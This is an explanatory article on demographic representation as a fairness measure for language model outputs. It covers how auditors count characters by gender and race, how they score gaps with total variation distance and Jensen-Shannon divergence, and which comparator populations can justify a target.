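# Demographic representation in language model outputs as a fairness measure

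## What does it mean to measure who appears in a model's text?

In research on language models, demographic representation means the share of each demographic group among the people in a model's generated text. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, continues whatever text it receives, using statistical patterns learned from a very large body of text. People ask chatbots for stories, exam questions, practice patients and customer profiles, and the answers are full of characters the users didn't describe. Auditors count those characters by gender, race and other attributes, compare the shares with some standard, and treat a large gap as a possible sign of unfairness.

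The request "write a short story about a doctor" is an open prompt, meaning that it asks for a person but leaves race and gender to the model. If the model names the doctor John, it hasn't made an error. Many doctors are men, and this one doesn't exist, so there is no fact about him to get wrong. *Who Should Be Generated?* (Zheng, He and colleagues, 2026) builds on the point that an invented character has no true demographic identity, so no single output can count as an error.

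A thousand stories about a doctor reveal more about a model than one story does, because of how models produce text. A model writes in small pieces, each a word or part of a word. At every step it assigns a probability to each possible next piece, and the software then draws one, usually with some randomness. When the story first needs a pronoun for the doctor, "he" might have a probability of 0.9 and "she" 0.1, and the draw determines the doctor's gender. Over many stories, each from a fresh conversation, the proportions of male and female doctors come close to the model's probabilities.

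The story about John could come from a model that makes the doctor a woman half the time or from one that never does. The first model would produce ten male doctors in a row only about once in a thousand attempts, so after such a run the second is a much better explanation. With a thousand stories, we can estimate the share of women to within about three percentage points. *Laissez-Faire Harms* (Shieh, Vassel and colleagues, 2024) used samples of that size, running 100 open prompts 1,000 times each on each of five models. One of the prompts asked for a very short story about an American doctor caring for a patient.

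Rauh, Mellor and colleagues (2022) distinguish instance harms from distributional harms in *Characteristics of Harmful Text*. A slur is an instance harm because a single output does the damage. The sentence "he was a doctor" is harmless alone, but a model that makes doctors male more often than any other gender could cause a distributional harm, which only shows up across many outputs. Whether the model's outputs count as skewed depends on the baseline, and researchers disagree about whether that should be the actual workforce, the whole population or equal shares.

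### Appearance, portrayal and treatment

The usual word for all of this is "bias", which is too broad to be much help. *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 146 papers on bias in language technology and found that they used the term for very different behaviours, often without explaining who is harmed or how. "Racial bias" meant unfairness to people mentioned in a text in some papers, and unfairness to the people who wrote it in others. For text about people, it helps to distinguish who appears, how the text portrays them, and how a model treats real or described people when it makes decisions about them.

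The doctor example concerns appearance, meaning who shows up in the text. In a more recent example, *Neutrality Bites* (2026), six models completed about 23,800 stories about animal characters. On average, the lead was masculine in 40.6% of stories and feminine in 2.2%, and in the rest it had a neutral pronoun or no gender. Among leads that were masculine or feminine, about one in twenty was feminine. Accurate labour statistics can't explain this imbalance, because none exist for animal characters.

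Portrayal concerns how members of a group come across in the text, and it can get worse even as they appear more often. In neutral classroom stories, pooled across the five models, Shieh and colleagues counted the name Sarah 11,699 times and Maria 550 times. When they asked for stories in which a star student helps a struggling one, Maria appeared 13,944 times and Sarah 16,864 times. An auditor who only counted names would report a huge improvement, but 97% of those Marias were the struggling student, compared with 35% of the Sarahs. The models date from 2023 and have long since been replaced, so the figures show that this can happen, but they are weak evidence about current systems.

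Some audits measure only portrayal. The template in *StereoTales* (2026) tells the model who the main character is and asks for about 200 words that reveal other attributes, such as schooling, housing and immigration status. A prompt like that can uncover a stereotype, but because the auditor has already chosen the character, it can't show whom the model would have written about otherwise.

Treatment concerns the decisions and advice a model gives about a person the user has introduced. A fairness measure of treatment tests whether the model's answer depends on that person's group when it shouldn't. The standard tool is a counterfactual audit, which changes only the stated or signalled group and checks whether the answer changes. *Detecting Sociodemographic Biases*, a study of nursing care plans written by GPT-4, found that plans for low-income patients were less likely to cover family support.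 It also found that experts rated the plans for socially advantaged groups as less safe, which most people would not have expected.

Demographic representation measures only who appears in a model's text. Doan, Chu and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness Definitions in Language Models Explained*, list it as one of four ways to evaluate large models. The others are stereotypical association, which is close to how groups are portrayed, counterfactual fairness, and performance disparities, where a model does a task better for some groups than for others. By their definition, a model passes on representation if its mentions of different groups closely match a reference distribution that the evaluator fixed in advance.

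Representation is harder to separate from stereotyping than the list suggests. A model that makes every doctor a man and every nurse a woman could still produce equal numbers of men and women overall, and only a count within each occupation would reveal the imbalance. Some researchers classify that count as a measure of representation, and others as a measure of stereotypical association. Either way, the auditor is counting who appears, so it is useful to know which people a published figure includes.

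### Why absence might matter

Writers on fairness divide the harms that automated systems cause social groups into two kinds. Allocational harm occurs when a system unfairly distributes resources or opportunities, such as loans or jobs. Representational harm occurs when a system shows some groups in a worse light than others, demeans them, or fails to recognise that they exist. These definitions roughly follow Blodgett and colleagues, who took the distinction from 2017 work by Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford and others. According to the summary in *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024), Crawford's list of representational harms explicitly includes under-representation.

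A story with a male doctor doesn't deprive anyone of a job, so any harm done by a thousand such stories is representational. In *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms*, Katzman, Wang and colleagues (2023) argue that this kind of harm affects the social standing of a whole group, not particular individuals. They count erasure as one form, because leaving a group out implies that its members don't deserve recognition. But they were writing about software that labels photographs. Such software can fail to tag a menorah that is in the picture, and a story with a male doctor contains no comparable omission.

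Applying the idea to fiction therefore takes an extra argument. Dhingra (2026), in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, uses "erasure" for groups that become statistically invisible across many outputs, but the term only describes the pattern, not what is wrong with it. Zheng and colleagues go further, arguing that a model filling open prompts distributes the possibility of being imagined in a role, so a group that is never imagined as a doctor has lost out on that even if every single story is fine. They draw on older media research that treated patterned absence from news and entertainment as a harm. Readers who think fiction has no obligation to represent any population will not find this compelling, and counting characters cannot settle the disagreement.

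A more practical argument is that absence affects the people who read the text. van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating the Modal Worker*, cite psychological research showing that people who don't see themselves in a profession are less likely to think it attainable, while role models who break the stereotype raise motivation and confidence. *Aspirational Affordances of AI* (2025) classes such effects as a separate category, aspirational harm, in which a system changes what people hope for, apart from any insult or lost opportunity. Shieh and colleagues worry most about learners, because schools have adopted chatbots as tutors and writing assistants that students use without a teacher in between. They point to stereotype threat, a drop in performance when something reminds people of a negative stereotype about their group, and note that the reminder can have this effect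 without the reader noticing it.

This argument is reasonable, but most of its evidence comes from elsewhere. Shieh and colleagues and van der Linden and colleagues analysed what models wrote but did not test how it affected readers. The argument also depends on scale. A pupil who works through hundreds of generated word problems might see the distribution, as might a publisher's whole readership, but someone who reads one story about a doctor would not.

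Many researchers have tried to strengthen the case by pointing to later allocational harm, arguing that a model that fails to portray women as engineers will also rate a female engineer's résumé lower. Dhingra likewise describes representational harms as possible precursors of allocational ones. They may be, but Blodgett and colleagues found that researchers mostly assumed this link. About a fifth of the papers they surveyed gave allocational harm as a motivation, and only four of the 146 proposed a way to measure or reduce it. They advised researchers to treat representational harm as bad in its own right and to say plainly why.

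A useful measure has to detect too much representation as well as too little, because more appearances are not always better. Van der Linden and colleagues give the example of Google's Gemini image generator, which produced pictures of people of color as Nazi soldiers. They also mention "diversity washing", where images signal an inclusiveness that the organisation lacks.

### From word probabilities to invented patients

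The measure began with single words. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, Brown and colleagues (2020) gave the model openings such as "The detective was a" for 388 occupations. They compared the probabilities that the next word would be male ("man", "male") or female. Male words were more likely for 83% of the occupations. The researchers had direct access to the probabilities, so they didn't need to generate stories and count the men and women in them. Their summary score, the average logarithm of the ratio of female to male probability, was −1.11. If the logarithm is natural, male words were typically about three times as probable as female ones. Inserting "competent" before the occupation moved the score to −2.14, which on the same assumption makes male words more than eight times as probable. Inserting "incompetent" barely changed the original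 score, moving it to −1.15.

To test for race, by contrast, Brown and colleagues named a race in each prompt and looked at the words that followed. The results therefore concern how GPT-3 portrayed each race and don't show which races it would have written about if the prompts had not named one. Brown and colleagues cautioned that their prompts had pushed the model to write about race.

A year later, DeepMind repeated the occupation test on its own model, Gopher, in *Scaling Language Models* (2021), and found that the measured bias depended on the list of gendered words, a problem that has never been fully resolved. The same model scored as much less biased when the researchers looked only for "male" and "female" than when they used a longer list.

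Liang and colleagues (2022), in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, made "demographic representation" a standard metric. Their benchmark suite, HELM, counts words that signify each group in a model's output and measures how far the rates are from a reference, which by default is equal shares. The metric was meant to detect both erasure and over-representation. HELM computed it on text from ordinary tasks, including question answering and summarisation. This makes it easy to run on many models but makes the score harder to interpret, since a summary of a news article will mention whoever was in the article.

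Later audits returned to people the model has to invent. Some used stories, as Shieh and colleagues did, and others used personas, which are short profiles of made-up people that designers and companies use to stand in for customers or workers. Van der Linden and colleagues had four models generate more than 1.5 million personas for 41 US occupations, using a form with fields for gender and ethnicity so that they didn't have to infer either from prose. Medical researchers have also had models invent patients. In *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women's cardiovascular symptoms*, a 2025 study, GPT-4 made 901 of 1,000 invented heart failure patients male, although only about half of real patients are. The researchers also changed only the gender in otherwise identical cases to see whether the diagnosis changed, so the study measured both who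 appears in the model's text and how the model treats people of different genders.

Race is harder to count than gender in running text. English pronouns indicate gender, but stories seldom state a character's race, so auditors often infer it from first names, which give only a probability. In the Florida voter records that Shieh and colleagues used, 72.3% of Marias are Latina. The categories are also mostly American. Van der Linden and colleagues used only two genders and four racial or ethnic groups so that they could compare their personas with US labor statistics. Zheng and colleagues range more widely than most, with prompts set in 12 geographic contexts.

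## How are the people in generated text counted and scored?

Suppose a model has written 100 short stories about an American engineer, with one engineer in each. A careful reader counts 60 White engineers, 5 Black, 10 Hispanic and 25 Asian. An auditor then measures these shares against a comparator, which can be any distribution. In this example, it is a population that is 60% White, 13% Black, 20% Hispanic and 7% Asian. These invented numbers show where each way of counting goes wrong and what each score measures.

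Audits often involve too many stories to read carefully, so auditors automate the count. They search for listed words, infer race from first names, have the model fill in a form, or have a second model label the people in the text.

### Word lists

Counting words takes the least effort of any method, and *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* specifies it in full. For gender, its benchmark suite HELM has a list of 20 female words, including "she", "her", "mother" and "niece", and a list of 20 male ones. The software counts every occurrence of these words in the model's outputs for a task, then divides each group's total by the combined total to get that group's share.

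The metric counts gendered words rather than people. The paper illustrates it with four one-sentence outputs. Three involve a mathematician, and the fourth has a father, son and daughter playing soccer. Together they contain five male words and two female ones, a distance of 0.214 from an equal split. Counting people instead would give four males and two females, a distance of 0.167. The two results differ because one mathematician "leaves his door open so he can get back easily" and is counted twice. In a longer story, a main character might contribute forty pronouns and a passer-by only one.

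The result also depends on the word list. *FairLangProc* (Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo, 2025) presents a software package that implements the same metric with whatever word lists and comparator the user supplies. Its usage example has three male words, four female words and four sentences. If we ignore capital letters, the sentences contain two words from each list. But they also contain "mother" and "aunt", which are on HELM's list. Using that list, the count is four female words to two male, and the distance from equal shares rises from 0 to 0.167. The short list only illustrates the code, but DeepMind had the same problem in a serious test of its Gopher model.

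For race, HELM counts surnames from lists of 20 White, 20 Asian and 16 Hispanic names. It has no list for Black people. If the five Black engineers in the example have the surnames Jackson and Williams, as many Black Americans do, HELM adds them to the White total, because both names are on the White list. If their surnames are unlisted, HELM doesn't count them. A model that never wrote about a Black person could still get a perfect score if surnames from the White, Asian and Hispanic lists came up equally often.

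Surnames are also rare in fiction. Shieh and colleagues found that 90.9% of the responses to their prompts referred to people by first name only, so HELM's surname lists would match almost nobody in those responses.

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* acknowledges that counts like these are brittle, and singles out a problem that linguists call marking. Writers tend to state a gender when it is unexpected, as in "male nurse", and leave it out when readers will assume it, so a word count gives too much weight to the exceptions.

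HELM also has a metric called stereotypical association, which repeats the count using only the outputs that contain a given word, then averages the results over a long list of words. For "mathematician", the four sentences contain three male words and one female word, a distance of 0.25. This metric is closer to what most people mean by a gender stereotype about a job. However, the software counts every gendered word in the output, so a story about a female mathematician and her three brothers could easily register as male.

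### First names

Shieh and colleagues converted first names into racial counts by dividing the number of people with a name who identify as a given race by the total number of people with that name. Each character adds the resulting fraction to each group's count. For example, a character named Maria adds 0.723 to the Latina count and a total of 0.277 to the counts for the other groups.

Shieh and colleagues count each name as fractions of several groups. They followed earlier work, which had found that fractions reduced the over- and undercounting caused by assigning each name to its most common group. Under that rule, every John would be counted as White, and Black characters with common names would be missed.

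The US census publishes only surnames, so Shieh and colleagues took the fractions from Florida voter records, which cover 27.4 million people and about 447,000 first names. The voters are 63.9% White, compared with 59.3% in the census figures. Another dataset, built from mortgage applications, is 82.3% White and only 4.2% Black, so using it would have made the same stories look considerably Whiter.

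Fractional counting also introduces error. The fractions are right on average for people drawn at random from Florida's voters, but a model doesn't choose its characters that way. If all ten Hispanic engineers in the example are named Maria, the method counts 7.2 Hispanic engineers, even if every story says that she is Mexican American. If a model described only White engineers and named them John and Sarah, the method would still count some of them as Black or Hispanic, because some voters with those names are. The method pulls every count towards the demographic mix of the voters and almost never gives a group a share of zero, so a very small share means that the names themselves must be heavily skewed.

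Some groups are missing from the fractions because the voter records include Middle Eastern and North African people under categories such as White, and combine Pacific Islanders with Asian people. Shieh and colleagues therefore paired the records with a second dataset of names. The fractions and categories would not suit stories set in another country, where people from any group may be named Maria.

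Software first has to find the names and gender references in each story. Shieh and colleagues trained a version of GPT-3.5 to do this on 150 hand-labelled examples and tested it on 4,600 other stories. Its precision (the share of its answers that were correct) was about 98% for both names and gender references. Its recall (the share of real ones it found) was 99% for names and 97% for gender references. These results are excellent, but they only cover this first step. Nobody can check the step from name to race in the same way, because the character has no race outside the story.

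### Forms and second models

An auditor can avoid inferring a person's group by making the model state it, as van der Linden and colleagues did with their persona form. Zheng and colleagues asked for stories that mention the main character's gender, race, religion and sexual orientation, and had the model list all four on separate lines at the end.

Having the model fill in a form makes the labels explicit, but the request may change who appears. Zheng and colleagues tested this by asking for one attribute in some prompts and all four in others, then comparing the answers on a scale from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (no overlap). Depending on the model, the racial distributions differed by 0.05 to 0.21, and the religious ones by up to 0.45. A count from a form therefore describes what the model writes when it fills in that form, and may be a poor guide to the people in ordinary stories.

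Free-text fields also produce labels that don't appear in the comparison data. When Zheng and colleagues matched race labels to national census categories, 29% of Claude Sonnet 5's labels had no match, compared with 1% of Qwen3.7-Max's. A fixed list of options would solve this problem, but it would rule out any character who doesn't fit one of them.

The remaining method leaves the prompt unchanged and gives the finished story to a second model, which extracts the labels. Without strict rules, that model might infer labels from the same stereotypes the audit is trying to measure. Zheng and colleagues therefore required their extractor to quote the exact words that support each label, and barred it from inferring anything from names, jobs, countries, clothing or food. An engineer called Priya who grew up in Mumbai gets no race label unless the story states her race. The quoted words must also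 describe the person being labeled. If Lin interviews Omar and Omar says he is Buddhist, Lin's religion stays blank.

Zheng and colleagues let the extractor infer some attributes from cues that are usually reliable. Pronouns and words like "mother" count as evidence of gender. If nothing else in the story indicates a character's sexual orientation, the extractor can use the gender of their partner, so it labels a woman with a wife as a lesbian, although she could be bisexual. The researchers disclose this shortcut and found that dropping it barely changed their results.

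One of the researchers labelled 432 outputs without seeing the extractor's answers. Against those labels, the extractor averaged 0.905 precision and 0.945 recall, so roughly one in ten of its labels was wrong. There was no second annotator, and some of the disagreements may be the researcher's mistakes. *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models* (Hirota, Boone and colleagues, 2026) reported about 97% agreement between people and a model that extracted details such as occupation from stories and judged which of several explanations was more technical. The paper's prompts asked for those details outright, which probably made the extraction easier.

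A rule that accepts only explicit evidence can't classify most stories, because they contain none. When Zheng and colleagues neither specified the main character's race nor asked the model to state it, the typical batch of 30 outputs had no usable statement of race. This was true of all six models, and the most in any batch was nine.

### People whose group is unknown

The usable-output rate is the share of outputs that yield a group label matching one of the comparator's categories. Zheng and colleagues call it the mapped-output rate. An output can be unusable because the text never mentions the group, the label fits no category, the extraction failed, or the model refused to answer. Auditors usually drop these outputs and calculate shares from the rest.

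The 100 engineers in the example might come from 200 stories, of which only half were usable. The auditor would still report that 5% are Black, but the share across all 200 could be anywhere from 2.5%, if none of the other 100 engineers is Black, to 52.5%, if all of them are. If the auditor had started with 105 stories, the range would be only 4.8% to 9.5%, so the share would be below the comparator's 13% even if all five missing engineers were Black. The reported figure is 5% in both cases, and a reader can't tell them apart without the usable-output rate.

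The range describes a real gap in the data when a story's label didn't fit a category or the extractor missed it. But if a story never mentions an engineer's race, the engineer doesn't have a hidden one, so the range describes what readers might imagine.

The missing cases also probably differ from the others. If a model writes "a Black engineer" when the engineer is Black but just "an engineer" when readers are supposed to picture a White one, the usable stories will overrepresent Black engineers. Collecting more stories won't correct this effect of marking.

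Zheng and colleagues calculated this kind of range for their own scores by assigning the missing cases to make the distance from the comparator as small as possible, and then as large as possible. The range was 0.50 to 0.61 for Claude Sonnet 5, which had many unmatched race labels, and 0.58 to 0.60 for Qwen3.7-Max. The study's main results use only batches in which every model had at least 20 usable outputs out of 30, which excluded 32 of the 60 batches for race.

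Refusals can be an even bigger problem in audits that ask a model to judge people. Hirota and colleagues took 300 prompts from each of four earlier benchmarks for models that accept images. A typical prompt shows a photograph and asks whether the person is a CEO or a secretary. GPT-5 refused between 49% and 97% of the prompts, depending on the benchmark, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet between 81% and 100%. The lowest rate for any of the five models was 35%. A bias score based on the remaining answers mostly reflects which prompts got past the model's safety training. Requests for fiction are refused much less often, and Hirota and colleagues had no refusals when they asked for a story about an imaginary person. In story audits, unstated race is usually the main reason outputs are unusable.

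An overall usable-output rate can hide differences between models. If one model states a character's race in every story and another in one story out of ten, they can still have the same racial shares and get the same score. Auditors therefore need to publish the rate for each model and attribute next to the score.

### Measuring the gap

The simplest measure, misrepresentation, is a group's share of the people in the generated text minus its share in the comparator, in percentage points. The representation ratio divides the first share by the second, so 1 means the shares match and 0.5 means the group's share in the text is half its share in the comparator.

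| Group | Generated | Comparator | Misrepresentation (points) | Representation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 60% | 60% | 0 | 1.00 |
| Black | 5% | 13% | −8 | 0.38 |
| Hispanic | 10% | 20% | −10 | 0.50 |
| Asian | 25% | 7% | +18 | 3.57 |

Which group is worse off depends on the measure. Hispanic engineers fall further below the comparator in points, but Black engineers fall further below it in proportion to their numbers.

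Both measures can mislead for very small groups. In the 2020 census figures that Zheng and colleagues use, non-Hispanic Native Hawaiians and other Pacific Islanders make up 0.19% of the US population. If a model never writes about them, their misrepresentation is −0.19 percentage points, which looks negligible, while the ratio is 0. But a thousand stories that matched the population would contain only about two such characters, and one more or fewer would change the ratio by about 0.5. It makes sense to report both measures, along with the raw count.

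To summarise all the groups in one number, most of the audits described here use total variation distance. With p for the generated shares, q for the comparator shares and a sum over the groups, the formula is:

TVD = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

In the example, the absolute differences are 0, 0.08, 0.10 and 0.18. They add up to 0.36, and half of that is 0.18. This is the share of characters who would have to change groups to produce a perfect match. Here, 18 of the 25 Asian engineers would have to change, 8 of them to Black and 10 to Hispanic.

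Replacing the comparator with equal shares of 25% raises the distance to 0.35. *Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations* (2025), which scores stories for gender and four ethnic groups, uses equal shares, as HELM does by default. The invented population is also 0.35 away from equal shares, so on this measure it is as skewed as the model's engineers, even though its share of Black people is more than twice as large as theirs.

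The comparator also determines the worst possible score. With equal shares and k groups, the worst case is a model that puts everyone in one group. That group is then 1 − 1/k above its equal share, which is also the distance. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* notes that this makes the maximum 0.5 for two genders and 2/3 for its three racial groups. For the four groups in the example, it is 0.75. A gender score of 0.5 therefore means the model leaves out one gender entirely, while a race score of 0.5 means a less extreme imbalance, so the two scores aren't directly comparable.

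When comparator shares are unequal, the maximum score depends on the smallest group's share. In the example, a model would score 0.93 if it made every engineer Asian but only 0.40 if it made every engineer White, because 60% of the comparator population is White. Total variation distance therefore gives a fairly low score to the failure that auditors may fear most, in which the largest group replaces everyone else.

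The distance also doesn't show which groups are overrepresented or underrepresented. If the 18 surplus engineers had been White instead of Asian, the shares would have been 78, 5, 10 and 7, and the distance would still have been 0.18. A single distance is therefore hard to interpret without the table of shares used to calculate it.

Zheng and colleagues use Jensen-Shannon divergence as their main score. To calculate it, the auditor first averages the two distributions, group by group, to get a midpoint m. She then measures how far each distribution is from the midpoint and averages the two results:

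JSD = ½ Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ / mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ / mᵢ), where mᵢ = (pᵢ + qᵢ) / 2

A group with a share of zero in one distribution adds nothing to that distribution's sum. With base-2 logarithms, the result ranges from 0 to 1. It stays finite even when a group appears in only one distribution, because the midpoint includes every group that appears in either. Simpler measures built on the same logarithms can become infinite in that case.

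The example has a midpoint of 60% White, 9% Black, 15% Hispanic and 16% Asian, and a divergence of 0.064. The Asian surplus contributes 0.039 of this, the Black shortfall 0.013 and the Hispanic shortfall 0.012. The Black shortfall contributes slightly more than the Hispanic one, although it is two points smaller, because it is proportionally larger. Total variation distance ranks the Hispanic shortfall above the Black one.

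The same engineers therefore score 0.18 on one scale and 0.064 on the other, although both scales run from 0 to 1, so a Jensen-Shannon figure from one audit isn't comparable with a total variation figure from another. Chance also raises the divergence, because a small sample from a perfectly matched model will rarely match exactly. When Zheng and colleagues simulated perfectly matched models using their study's sample sizes, the typical score was about 0.03.

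### Measuring spread

Some measures don't need a comparator. Shannon entropy describes how evenly people are spread across the groups:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Entropy is 0 bits when everyone belongs to one group and reaches its maximum when all shares are equal, which for four groups is 2 bits. A simpler measure is the share of the most common group. Both measures detect modal generation well, in which a model gives nearly every person in a role the same group although the real population is mixed. If all 100 engineers were White, the entropy would be 0 bits and the share of the most common group would be 100%.

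Both measures give similar results for the generated engineers in the example and the comparator population. Entropy is about 1.49 bits for the engineers and 1.56 for the population, and the largest group makes up 60% of each. The entropy values are close because entropy depends on the sizes of the shares, not on which group has which share. In order of size, the shares are 60%, 25%, 10% and 5% for the engineers and 60%, 20%, 13% and 7% for the population. But the second-largest group is Asian among the engineers and Hispanic in the population, a mismatch that neither measure captures.

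Higher entropy isn't necessarily better. Zheng and colleagues note that maximising it gives every category an equal share, whatever the size of the groups. An auditor who rewards higher entropy is therefore implicitly using equal shares as the comparator.

All of these scores can also change depending on whether the auditor computes them across all the stories or within each occupation. If every doctor is a man and every nurse a woman, in equal numbers, the stories as a whole have the maximum entropy and a distance of 0 from equal shares. Within each occupation, the entropy is 0 and the distance is 0.5. Scoring race and gender separately can hide a similar imbalance. Half of the engineers in the example could be women even if none of them were Black women.

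### When official categories overlap

All the formulas for comparing distributions assume that each person belongs to exactly one group. But US labour statistics treat Hispanic origin as separate from race, so a Hispanic worker can be of any race and also appears in the figures for White, Black or Asian workers. The published shares for the four groups therefore add up to more than 100%.

Hispanic people make up 20% of the example population, and of those 20 percentage points, 18 might be White and 2 Black. A labour table would then show 78% White, 15% Black, 20% Hispanic and 7% Asian, a total of 120%. An auditor who copied these figures into the comparator column would conclude that the model under-represents White engineers by 18 points, when it matches their share exactly. The formula for total variation distance would give 0.28 instead of 0.18, and the result would lose its usual meaning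 because shares that total 120% aren't a probability distribution.

Scaling the figures down so they add up to 100% doesn't help much. It gives 65% White, 12.5% Black, 16.7% Hispanic and 5.8% Asian. The distance is then 0.19, close to the right answer, but the table still shows a false White shortfall of 5 points.

One solution is to use a source whose groups don't overlap. Zheng and colleagues took their US shares from a Census Bureau table that puts Hispanic people of every race in one category and divides everyone else by race. The shares are 57.8% White, 18.7% Hispanic, 12.1% Black and 5.9% Asian, with the rest in smaller categories. However, the table covers the whole population, and an auditor who wants figures for engineers may only have ones that also count Hispanic people in the racial groups. The auditor can then have the model fill in separate fields for race and Hispanic origin,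 and compare each with its own official figure.

Otherwise, the auditor needs a rule for dividing people between groups. Zheng and colleagues set out the general form, in which each person has a weight for every category and the weights add up to one. For example, a White Hispanic engineer could count as half White and half Hispanic. The auditor has to state the rule and apply it to both the stories and the comparator. If she can't, Zheng and colleagues advise against calculating a score.

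## What should the counts be compared with?

In July 2026, Zheng and colleagues asked each of six models 30 times to create a character who was a chief executive in the United States. Between 77% and 100% of the characters were women, depending on the model. These shares could be compared with women's share of chief executive jobs in the country (33.0%), their share of its residents (49.8%), or an even split (50.0%).

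The share of women among the models' characters is higher than any of these figures, by 44 to 67 percentage points compared with real chief executives and by 27 to 50 compared with residents. Whether that is unfair depends on what the characters are for. Someone who wants stories to show girls a job that few women hold might be pleased, while someone who wants stories to resemble real boardrooms would see a serious distortion. Counting more characters wouldn't settle their disagreement, because they could already agree on every number.

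When outputs are less extreme, the choice of comparator can change even the direction of the error. If 45% of a model's chief executives were women, that would be 12 points too many compared with the workforce and 5 too few compared with residents. In *Female Librarians and Male Computer Programmers?*, Singh, Chayko and colleagues (2019) scored the same counts of online images twice, first against labour statistics and then with credit for moving towards an even split. A higher share of male nurses than in the labour statistics counts as an error under the first method and an improvement under the second.

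Zheng and colleagues think audits usually take a comparator as given and never argue that the outputs ought to match it. They call this the missing-target problem, because they use "target" only for a comparator that somebody has made that argument for.

### The candidates

Researchers had a similar debate about image search a decade ago. *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations* (Kay, Matuszek and Munson, 2015) compared the top Google images for 45 occupations with US labour statistics and described three ways to set the gender mix. A stereotype model accepts or exaggerates the existing skew, a reality model matches the workforce, and a balanced model shows equal numbers of men and women. Google's results were slightly exaggerated, and participants rated results more highly when they fitted the stereotype, so a company that follows user ratings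 may end up with the stereotype model. The researchers did not take a side. Munson said in the University of Washington's *Who's a CEO?* (2015) that designers might reach different conclusions but should at least choose consciously.

Comparing the counts with current occupational shares corresponds to the reality model. The best argument for it is that people learn about the world from what they see. When Kay and colleagues showed people manipulated search results, those results accounted for about 7% of their later estimate of women's share of an occupation. Someone who read only about female chief executives might conclude that women no longer have trouble reaching the top. A company that generates personas to stand in for real workers also needs them to match the workforce. The main objection is that current shares reflect who got the job, including any effects of discrimination, and a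 model that matches them presents the result as normal.

Occupational figures also depend on how statisticians group jobs. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026), an audit of image generators, compares pictures of cleaners with a workforce that is 46% female. That figure combines janitors and building cleaners, who are about 29% female, with maids and housekeeping cleaners, who are about 89% female. A model could match the combined figure and still be badly wrong about both jobs. A broader option is to compare with the whole workforce, which is 47.1% female according to the labour statistics in *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026). This comparator doesn't reflect the barriers to becoming a chief executive, but it still reflects whatever stops people from working at all.

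Comparing the counts with the resident population avoids both problems, because everyone who lives in a place counts once, whether or not employers would hire them. But it gives every job the same mix, so about half of all nurses would be men, which many readers would find odd. Very small groups would also almost never appear. Evaluators must also decide which population to use, since they could choose citizens, speakers of the language, the intended audience or the model's users instead of residents.

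The balanced model gives every group an equal share. It requires no population data, and it is a sensitive test for erasure because small groups get as much space as large ones. For two genders, equal shares are almost the same as shares of the resident population, but for race they depend heavily on the list of categories. The census for England and Wales has five broad ethnic groups, so equal shares would make 20% of characters White, compared with 81.7% of residents. The Canadian classification that Zheng and colleagues use has 13 categories, including separate ones for Chinese, Korean and Japanese people. Equal shares would give those three groups 23% of the characters, although they make up 5.6% of the population. People who aren't a visible minority make up 73.5% of the population but would get 7.7% of the characters.

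If Statistics Canada merged the Chinese, Korean and Japanese categories, their combined equal share would fall from 23% to 9%, even though the population had not changed. Under a population target, the merged category's share would be the sum of the three old shares. This sensitivity to how categories are drawn is a strong objection to equal shares as a general standard for race, though it matters less to someone with an independent reason to care about a particular list of groups.

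The obvious comparison for invented patients is with disease prevalence, meaning how common a condition is in each group. Students learn from these cases whom to expect in a clinic, so equal shares would mislead them when a disease is more common in one group. But recorded prevalence includes only people with a diagnosis. If doctors often miss a disease in women, students who practise on cases that match the records will learn to miss it too. A teacher might also want unusual cases to appear more often than they do in a clinic.

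A more modest standard is a minimum level of visibility, which requires only that no group fall below a certain share. It addresses erasure without claiming that any exact mix is correct. Suppose the minimum is 5% for each of the eight categories in the US census table. Four of them are below that level and together make up 5.5% of the population. Raising each to 5% brings their total to 20%, and the extra 14.5 points must come from White, Hispanic, Black and Asian characters in proportions the rule doesn't specify. This is a problem for a developer who wants to train a model towards an exact mix. An auditor who only wants a pass or a fail can ignore it, but still has to justify the 5% figure and the choice of groups. Zheng and colleagues point out that a small group isn't necessarily a marginalised one, and that a national minority can be a regional majority.

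An auditor can also describe what the model does without setting a target. Rios-Sialer (2026), in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, argues that diversity is meaningful only in context, and that users, evaluators and affected communities should decide which differences count. In his experiment, Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote love stories about a nurse, who by default was a woman in a relationship with a man. When the opening made the nurse male, same-sex relationships became more common. Sometimes the model made the nurse a woman even after the words "nurse and his partner". These findings are informative without census data to compare them with. But a description doesn't tell a developer whether to change the model, and leaving it unchanged is also a choice about who appears in its outputs.

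### What it takes to justify a target

Zheng and colleagues argue that an auditor has to answer four questions before a population figure can become a target. They call the answers commitments, and give their own for ordinary stories set in the present day:

1. What do the outputs distribute, and for what use? They distribute the possibility of being imagined in a role, and each story's main character counts once.
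2. Whose representation matters? The people who live in the place named in the prompt.
3. How much does each person count? Equally, so each group gets its share of the population.
4. Which data and categories measure those shares? Mostly censuses and population estimates, with surveys for sexual orientation.

None of these answers depends on the job, so the target is the same for doctors, cleaners and chief executives. An auditor who can't defend an answer to one of the questions has no target, and Zheng and colleagues think she shouldn't give a score in that case.

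The most contentious answer is that the counts should be compared with the resident population rather than the current workforce. The argument is that a workforce results from a long process in which people develop their abilities in unequal circumstances, employers measure those abilities imperfectly, and then some people get hired. Unfairness can enter at any stage, and the final percentages don't show how much of a gap is unfair. Even accurate labour statistics therefore don't justify using the current workforce as the standard. The resident population includes people whether or not they were hired.

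The case against relying on labour statistics by default is convincing. But using a census needs justification too, because borders and immigration laws have their own history of injustice. Zheng and colleagues accept this, but reply that residence identifies the public that the story represents, whereas holding the job does not. This assumes that the place determines who counts as part of that public, while the job only describes the character. The prompt names both equally plainly, and they acknowledge that its wording doesn't entail this assumption.

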